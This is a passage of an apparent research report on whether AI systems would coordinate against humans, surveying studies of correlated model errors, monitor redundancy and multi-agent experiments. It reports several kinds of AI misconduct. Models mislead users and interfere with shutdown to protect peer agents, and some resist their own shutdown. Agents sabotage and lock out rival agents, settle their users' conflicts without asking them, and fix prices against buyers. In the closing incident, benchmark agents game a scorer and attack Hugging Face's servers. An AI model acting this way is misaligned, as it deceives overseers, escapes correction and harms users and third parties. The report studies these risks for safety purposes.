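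Colonisers usually wanted something local people could supply. In 1750 a visitor to Niagara saw about 200 people, most of them Iroquois, carrying furs past the falls for wages. At another portage, Oneida men drove away colonists who offered to carry traders' goods for less. Advanced AIs with robots might not need human carriers, soldiers or customers, so the closer parallel may be the settlers, who wanted Iroquois land far more than Iroquois labour and were much harder to bargain with.

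Colonial powers also grew more slowly than AIs could. New York's population doubled about every 23 years between 1740 and 1770, and France had to send soldiers across an ocean before Montcalm could treat his native allies as unnecessary. An AI can copy itself as fast as it can get computers to run the copies. Humans might therefore have nothing left to offer very soon after the first signs that AIs need them less.

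Britain and France could not verify each other's intentions, so a promise to leave a buffer state alone was hard to believe. AIs that could reliably inspect each other might avoid this problem, but inspection would help them agree to divide a weaker party, as Poland's neighbors did, as readily as it would help them agree to spare one, as Britain and France did with central Siam.

The last difference favours humans. People build AIs, choose how to train them and own the computers they run on. The Iroquois had no say in training the officers who invaded their country, and Poland couldn't disable the Prussian army. People can also use their advantages before AIs become powerful, while colonised peoples usually met strangers who were already armed. Some AIs may do exactly what their owners want. Those AIs would be more like an empire's army than a rival empire, and the weak parties would be the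 people without such AIs.

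## Experiments on how alike different AI models are

A weak party gains from having several strong neighbours only if they don't all make the same choices. The Iroquois could turn to France when Britain refused them because the two empires wanted different things. Many AI systems might offer people no such alternative. If the systems all miss the same danger, or all want the same thing, they act alike even without an agreement, and people have fewer independent checks than there are systems.

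*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hiring market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since weak candidates should rank low everywhere. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has far fewer alternatives than the number of firms suggests.

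### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two good models often agree simply because both are usually right, so a fair test of likeness has to remove this effect. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly, independently of each other. Both are right on 81 percent and both are wrong on 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent. Two independent models that are right half the time match on only 50 percent. A standard correction compares the observed rate of matches, c_obs, with the rate expected by chance, c_exp:

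(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

If the two models with 90 percent accuracy actually match on 91 percent of questions, the score is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between independence and always being right or wrong on the same questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

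The researchers also had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. This is a problem for plans in which AIs supervise each other, because a grader that relies on its own knowledge will pass an answer that repeats its mistake.

Kim and colleagues used a simpler test. They measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, regardless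 of who built them.

### Hard questions

Unrelated models can look alike because some questions are hard for all models. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. Two models each get 90 percent of the easy questions and 10 percent of the hard ones right, independently within each half. Both score 50 percent overall, so the correction above puts the match rate expected by chance at 50 percent. Their results actually match on 82 percent of questions, which gives a similarity score of 0.64, even though the models have in common only which questions are hard for them.

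Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards, allowing for question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own results, so a mistake that every model shares looks just like a hard question. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but a correlation between them appeared as other developers' models were added to the sample. Jo and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet tell from the data whether a set of models is independent or so uniform that its uniformity is hidden.

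In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families. They gave more weight to questions that most models find easy, because difficulty is less likely to explain shared failures on those questions. Models still failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The researchers suspect overlapping training data and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, but their test doesn't identify the cause.

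People also fail together on hard questions, and studies disagree on whether AI models do so more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations for human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. However, *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that programs written by AIs tended to fail together less than programs written by people. The human and AI programs often failed on different tests, which is a good reason to keep people among the checkers.

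If 20 AI monitors all miss a dangerous plan, it gets through whether they missed it because it was subtle or because they had all learned from the same bad data. But the cause matters for the remedy. Adding differently trained models might fix the problem if the cause was bad data, but not if it was the plan's subtlety.

### How many independent checks?

A formula from statistics converts a group of correlated systems into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose n systems each estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have the same variance v (the average squared distance from the mean error), and every pair has the same correlation r. The error of their average then has the variance

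v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent systems would have the variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of systems:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 20 systems, the effective number of independent systems, m, is about 6.9 if the correlation r is 0.1, but only 1.9 if r is 0.5. Adding more systems soon makes little difference, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 when r is 0.5.

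Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. On 400 pairs of answers, they found:

| Judges | Number | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
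| The same three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus the five open models, one prompt each | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three judges from rival companies amount to fewer than one and a half independent judges, so agreement among them adds little to the verdict of one. They were still right far more often than the ten small judges, so a low effective number of judges doesn't mean that the judges are bad.

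Using models from different developers also did little to prevent shared errors. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among the three Gemini models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, likewise found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. But the choice of model and task can make a large difference. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that eight models had nearly the same pattern of errors over 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, while Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.2 with the rest.

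That result also breaks one of the formula's assumptions, that every pair is equally correlated. Its other assumptions are that all systems have errors of the same size and that people average their answers. Most importantly for safety, the formula doesn't give the chance that every system fails at once. Suppose three monitors each miss half of all attacks and no pair is correlated, so the formula gives m = 3. If the monitors are fully independent, all three miss an attack one time in eight. If the number of monitors that miss is always odd, with the four possible combinations equally likely, all three miss one time in four. If the number is always even, they never all miss.

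*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and tests it on 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, while a statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair predicted 2.3 percent. The exact ratio is uncertain because 17 is a small number, and errors in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, the higher observed rate is worrying for anyone relying on many monitors to stop an attack, because pairwise correlations can understate how often all of them fail together.

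### Sameness in open-ended answers

Different models can also give similar answers when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and analysed 25 of the models in detail. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71 to 82 percent. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

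In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found a river in 80.5 percent of metaphors for time from 15 newer models, but they dispute Jiang and colleagues' broader conclusion. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of these pairs passed the original study's threshold of 80 percent similarity. The original pairs still passed it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics, and neither study had people write answers for comparison. Changing the prompt made the answers more diverse, and since users can reduce the sameness this way, it is a weak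 obstacle to using models for different purposes.

### Comparing values and preferences

Models' mistakes and metaphors are weak evidence of what they would do with power, so studies of their values are more relevant. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave five American and five Chinese models thousands of choices based on requests for advice on Reddit. Each option expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence, and the researchers recorded how often each model chose each value. The correlation between these frequencies was 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, but ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs of people.

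The contrast is probably exaggerated, because each person answered about 110 questions while most models answered 15,000, several times each, so the human profiles contain much more random variation. Two models with the same overall profile can also choose differently in individual cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared individual ethical verdicts and found that leading models agreed with each other 91 percent of the time, only slightly more often than people did, at 88 percent. Even when verdicts match, the moral reasons for them could differ.

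Other tests look for cases where models disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four developers more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two respectable values. The models diverged widely on over 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the count doesn't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. But an independent check would be most useful for hard choices like these.

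Models' stated values may also differ from their behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' study, the models' answers to a questionnaire about values correlated only about 0.3 with their choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made 20 models start work on the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences among types of question, with a typical correlation of 0.79, but for occupational tasks this fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and some pairs had almost nothing in common. Nearly all the models wrote contemplative essays when given free time to write, but when given a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew mathematical patterns while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. If models are less alike when they act than when they talk, tests based on conversation will overstate the similarity of the AI agents that matter most to questions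 of power.

### From likeness to power

AI models that make the same errors can still have different aims. Two copies of a chess program have the same weaknesses, but each tries to beat the other. Similarly, if rival banks rent copies of one model, those copies can make the same mistake while pursuing different goals. Even AIs with similar preferences can come into conflict, if each wants the same scarce computers for itself.

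These experiments also don't establish that AIs could cooperate by predicting each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an AI needed to be at least 75 percent confident that the other would make the same choice it did, whether it cooperated or defected. When models both got an exam question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, but that doesn't measure how often they would make the same choice in the dilemma. Experiments in which AI agents interact are a more direct test.

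Models can also be alike in behaving well. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that more capable models had more similar preferences over outcomes and were generally more opposed to gaining power by force. If every model refused to help with a coup, a would-be dictator would gain nothing by switching suppliers. But the study also found that more capable models were more opposed to having their values changed. If that preference affected how they acted, developers might meet the same resistance in every model they tried to correct.

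Suppose each of the five model families from the start of this report has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one family is aligned is about 41 percent. If there is instead an even chance that shared training methods decide the result for all five at once, and the results are otherwise independent, the correlation between families is 0.5 and the chance falls to 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.41, or about 25 percent. None of these experiments measures the correlation in alignment, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

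If each family instead has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, the same correlation raises the chance that all five are aligned from 59 percent to about 75 percent. Similarity between families therefore makes people less safe if one aligned family would be enough to protect them, but safer if one misaligned family would be enough to overpower them.

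## Experiments on cooperation and conflict among AI agents

Models that answer exam questions alike may still cooperate poorly, and the best evidence on this comes from experiments that put several AI agents together. An agent here is a language model that can act by itself, for instance by running programs or sending messages. Yudkowsky expects AIs from different developers, working for rival principals, to ally at the expense of humans. None of the experiments described here has all of these features, so for each one it matters whether the agents ran on the same model, whether they had different principals, and which people lost.

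### Games with visible code

In theory, programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can make use of this. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the code had no comments or descriptive class names, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers scrambled every name in the code.

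Pairs of agents then wrote programs to play against each other in ten matches of ten rounds. After each match, each agent saw the other's program and could rewrite its own. All the agents ran on Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to deceive whenever it helped. All three types generally scored best against the cooperative agents. The other two types exploited them, but only moderately.

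Reading code mattered less than the theory suggests. The programs consulted their opponent's code most in the first match, then relied mainly on the history of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma they drifted towards versions of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs in this experiment, two such programs each get 3 points per round, or 30 per match. A program that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total. Tit-for-tat works between any players who meet repeatedly, including people, so it doesn't give AIs a special advantage.

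Cooperation also depended on the game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the types with the highest scores spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could end up stable. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, and taking the other player's coins hurts that player, the purely selfish type took over.

These games had no human participants who could gain or lose. The agents showed each other only short programs, not the networks that wrote them. An agent could publish an honest program in one match and a treacherous one in the next, so the experiment doesn't test the hard part of mutual inspection, which is inspecting the network itself.

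### Agreement without a purpose

Agents can also conform when they have nothing to gain from it. Giordano De Marzo, a computational social scientist at the University of Konstanz, and his colleagues gave each agent in a group one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, and the prompts never told them to agree. Most models still tended to pick the more popular option, and whole groups ended up with the same one, as Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*.

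The ten models came from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. All of them followed the same mathematical law, which physicists use for magnets, and differed in a single number that the researchers call the majority force. In the standard form of that law, if m is the gap between the two options' shares and β is the force, an agent picks the leading option with probability

½(1 + tanh(βm)).

Suppose 55 percent of a group favours one option, so m is 0.1. If β is 2, the next agent has about a 60 percent chance of picking that option, and the lead tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the chance is only 52.5 percent, and the lead tends to shrink. The group moves towards consensus when β is above 1.

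Large groups can still split, because agreement becomes exponentially unlikely beyond a certain size. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups, and developers have since replaced all four with much stronger ones.

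De Marzo warns that individually aligned agents could settle into a bad collective state just by conforming. He also says that the experiment shows only a basic ingredient of cooperation. The choice had no consequences, so the agents had no shared aim and no reason to keep to the agreement if it put them at a disadvantage, and a pact against humans would need both.

AI agents can fail to cooperate because they all make the same choice. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had to send a job to one of two resources. Resource A could complete six jobs and resource B two. All the agents saw a record of an earlier success at A, and none could see what the others were choosing. In all 24 runs of one set-up with Anthropic's Haiku model, every agent chose A, so only six jobs were completed and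 B was left idle. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 70 percent, the group would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average. Identical agents with identical information need a way to make different choices, such as choosing at random or communicating.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports similar failures among copies of Claude. Agents that shared a queue with limited capacity flooded it, and in one run 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. This result counts somewhat against the idea that AIs will cooperate because they reason alike, since these copies all made the same wrong choice. It is only one example, and better reasoners might do better.

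### Agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic also tested what happens when copies of one model receive conflicting orders. Three agents on a shared machine each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. None knew about the others at first. At most one could succeed, so in effect they were working for users with incompatible wishes. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each of several Claude models.

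With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine, and disguised their own software as a rival's. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With the much more capable Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although its agents sometimes locked the others out first and then restored their access.

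Shared training evidently did not make the copies loyal to each other. Their instructions determined which side they were on, as happens when rival banks rent the same model. This is reassuring about one version of the alliance argument, which says that a million copies would act as one simply because they are copies.

The way the truces came about is less reassuring. In many of them, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in, which left the decision with people. But in several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but still favour Rust. It won, and the other two gave up what their users had asked for. Not every user could have got what they wanted, and a contest is a better way to decide than sabotage, but the agents settled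 a dispute between their users without asking them.

Agents with rival goals cooperated much faster when all of them could profit. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

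A standard calculation shows why this can pay. If n sellers keep to a high price, each gets 1/n of the total profit in every round. A seller that undercuts the rest gets almost all of the profit once, and nothing afterwards if a price war follows. With a discount factor γ from one round to the next, keeping to the high price is better if

(1/n) / (1 − γ) > 1, which means γ > 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight, so adding competitors makes collusion harder. But sellers that adjust their prices every day would easily pass either threshold. Simple pricing algorithms can also collude.

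Each agent in this market did what its seller wanted, and the buyers lost because the sellers had a common interest against them. People who expect competition between AIs to protect them should worry about this case at least as much as about disloyal AIs, because aligning the agents better with their sellers would not help the buyers.

### One agent each, or one agent for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the most direct test of many AIs against one. It compared a single agent that served every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users had different goals and shared a scarce resource, but useful compromises were possible. The study covered 77 scenarios and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and all agents in a team used the same model.

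In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. In another, programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, which had to move somebody else's routine appointment to fit them in. The results for two Anthropic models were:

| Environment and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one agent per user | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one agent per user |
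|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The teams in the table could communicate. Without communication, the share in the first row fell to 7 percent for Opus 5 and 2 percent for Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also leave notes on patients' records, Opus 5 agents had a success rate of 81 percent when they couldn't message each other and about 70 percent when they could. In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group orders and trips, and the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

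Most of these failures didn't come from fighting. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5. Among the personal assistants, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but about half the time, depending on the model, that agent had already ordered when the message arrived.

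GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better total results, but a score based on total value doesn't measure the loss of control for users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

These results suggest a pressure towards centralisation even without a conspiracy. If a shared coordinator gets twice as much out of the same budget, users with separate agents have good reason to hand their decisions to it. Whoever controls the coordinator then decides whose work comes first. The coordinator in the experiment served all users and had no owner with interests of its own, so the study measures what people could gain from a trustworthy central agent, but not the risk of depending on one that favours its owner.

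People may not have to choose between the two. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 percent, above the ordinary coordinator. Among the personal assistants, 73 percent of failed Opus 5 cases succeeded when rerun on a platform that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46 percent when they were simply rerun. Separate agents can therefore work well under common rules, but somebody has to make those rules, and Paliskara and colleagues point out that nobody may be in a position to do so in systems that arise without a designer.

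Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) that greater capability won't solve such problems by itself. In their example, AI reservation services make false bookings to secure tables for their users, and restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. The restaurants end up fully booked but half empty, even though every system does its job. They argue that developers train models mostly in environments that don't react, so the models learn little about situations where other parties adapt to them. Mythos 5's truces suggest that newer models can improve anyway, though Anthropic found that the ability to make peace didn't rise steadily with other abilities.

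### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a team of agents can behave worse than a single agent even when they all share a model and a principal. In the main experiment, one Claude agent acted as manager and eight others wrote parts of a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge $500. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

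No agent could both keep to the budget and treat every patient with sepsis. With 100 patients, the budget allowed only 14 treatments (14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000), but 28 of the patients in the test group had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget would therefore miss at least half of them. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. So an operator who has tested a model alone, or in a team on one task, can't predict how it will behave in a team on another task.

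In the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents was mostly due to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the program and were less likely to test the whole program or fix dangers they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. In the recommender task, they explained the gap much less clearly.

Plans to have AIs watch each other should take account of the results from Srinivasan and colleagues, who had agents review each other's work and, in some versions, told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Neither measure reliably closed the gap. In Yudkowsky's example, the checking AI stays silent because it has made a deal with the designer. The reviewers in the experiment had no such deal and no hidden aims, but people would still have died if the patients had been real.

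The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over the whole program's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Ten consulting tasks gave broadly similar results for Opus 4.1, while most other models showed smaller gaps. All the teams ran on Claude models with one set of goals, so it is an open question whether agents from rival developers would check each other more carefully.

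*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a more realistic setting. The agents had email accounts, file access and lasting memory, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. An agent that obeys strangers does a poor job of protecting its owner's power, even if it would never join other AIs against humans.

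### Protecting other models from shutdown

The experiments most relevant to the fear of an alliance among AI systems test whether a model will help people shut down another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. SSON's *Where Control Breaks in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a basic version of the experiment, in which one agent evaluated another's work and a low enough score would lead to the other being shut down. Nobody asked the evaluator to protect the other agent or rewarded it for doing so.

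All eight models sometimes protected the other agent against their users' instructions, for example by giving misleading information or interfering with the shutdown. The rates varied widely and reached 99 percent in some cases. The models protected the other agent more often if it had cooperated in the past, but they also protected agents they recognised as uncooperative. According to SSON, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly instead of acting in secret, which is much easier for people to deal with.

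Some models also became more protective of themselves when another AI was present. The Jerusalem Post reports that Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown in 31 percent of runs with another agent present and in 1 percent without one. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) offers weaker support, citing the German newspaper Bild on a study from Stuttgart and Oxford in which agents tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3 percent of cases.

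In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the behaviour may come from a general reluctance to harm other agents, "something resembling AI solidarity", or a habit of protecting others that the models picked up from humans. Critics in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) think the apparent loyalty may be imitation of human social behaviour. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute says the models are "just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better.

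The explanation matters little to somebody who needs to switch off a dangerous system today, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the models would do with more power. A model that objects to destroying anything it sees as a trusted colleague might defend a human colleague just as stubbornly, while one that sides with AIs because they are AIs would not. To tell these apart, researchers have to test situations where an AI's interests conflict with a person's. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up that reproduced the behaviour in two ordinary tools for AI agents, includes scenarios in which saving the other AI comes at the expense of its trusted human partner.

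Even if the models do prefer AIs, protecting one from shutdown is far from forming a coalition with it. The model encountered the protected agent mainly as a description of past dealings. The agent offered nothing in return, and the two had no gains to divide. The experiment involved no bargain, though a favour of this kind could make a later one easier.

The results weaken the safeguard of using several monitors, which adds little protection if the same circumstances lead all of them to shield an AI they should report. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility for copies of one model, since they may all behave badly at once. The peer-preservation results make it plausible for models from different developers too, though they don't measure how often the models would fail together.

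### When agents cooperate, and with whom

| Experiment | Same model within each group? | Different principals? | Who lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with visible code | Yes | Rival players, no principals | Only other players |
| Agreement in groups of up to 1,000 | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Incompatible programming tasks | Yes | In effect | Users whose work the agents wrecked or gave up |
| Price setting | Yes | Rival sellers | Buyers |
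| One agent per user | Yes | Yes | Users as a group |
| Teams building one program | Yes | No | Simulated patients and readers |
| Protection from shutdown | Other agent mostly a description | No | Whoever wanted the shutdown |

Agents with rival goals fought over the program that only one of them could rewrite, but cooperated to raise prices when all of them could do so. The incentives in each task explain the difference better than any general attitude of AIs towards each other. The results also fit the earlier point that AIs with different aims will bargain if they can all gain from it.

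The least tested question is whether agents from different developers would cooperate with each other. Models from six companies will each protect another agent, so they share a tendency, as do the three model families in De Marzo's experiment. But this doesn't show that a GPT agent and a Gemini agent would rely on each other. A pricing game between Claude, GPT and Gemini agents, each working for a different firm, would be a cheap and useful test. Agents from different developers may be worse at predicting each other, but the Claude agents that matched prices from a public list didn't need information about which models the other agents were running.

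These experiments also don't show that AI agents want to take power from humans. The pricing agents hurt buyers because they were told to make a profit. The sepsis teams missed patients because no agent was responsible for the overall result. Protecting another model from shutdown comes closest to taking power, since it defies human instructions, but the models were protecting one particular agent and didn't try to gain control for AIs in general. Yudkowsky's argument concerns AIs whose aims already conflict with human ones, and giving agents ordinary tasks can't show how many such AIs there will be.

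The experiments give better evidence about agents' ability to cooperate, which is growing. In one of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, and each held facts that the others lacked. The facts they had in common favored the wrong option, so they could succeed only by sharing the rest and believing each other. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

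The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the problem as getting agents to cooperate without also getting collusion or conflict. Developers want agents that understand what others are after, keep agreements and settle disputes quickly, because such agents waste less of their users' time and money. Agents would need the same skills to fix prices or to settle matters without consulting the people they act for. Training can make agents better at cooperating, but people outside a deal are safe only if the agents also refuse some kinds of cooperation.

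## Coordination among AI systems seen in practice

In those experiments, researchers decided which agents took part and how they could communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to write to each other, and hundreds of them went on to attack another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and reasoning records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

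### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models can hack. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are unintentionally impossible.

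On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents in a shared system and left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents with impossible tasks all still tried to get a passing score. They soon worked out the hidden data without using the flaw, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject the answer, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. On 11 July this led them to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where most of them hoped to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. Of 533 agents that were active at the time and had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 percent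 joined quickly.

That percentage describes a selected group, since the board mainly attracted agents that were already looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of them. Nobody knows what the others would have done if they had found the board.

As far as the investigators know, the check that the agents feared didn't exist, and the agents could have passed by handing in the data. They had read a paper about the benchmark and drawn the same wrong conclusion from it. A thousand agents could evidently do a lot of work, but because they were similar, their number did little to protect the group against a shared mistake.

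### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent decided to delegate. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. But it had no permanent authority. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest when its own assignments there produced nothing useful.

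Excluding files, about 53 percent of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify shared information or ideas rather than giving orders. Another 27 percent asked for something, and only about 5 percent were mainly about coordination.

The agents also developed rules for shared resources. They could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one team, the agent that owned a shared file stopped answering. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and replaced the file when none came. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

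Other agents cooperated less well. One gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead because nobody had objected. Another asked everyone to hold off, found that someone had changed its work anyway, and suspected recklessness or malice.

After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents had set up such signatures by 13 July. A signature proves who made a promise, but not that the sender will keep it. The agents cooperated without inspecting one another, probably because few had anything to gain by cheating the others.

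### Risking their own tasks for the group

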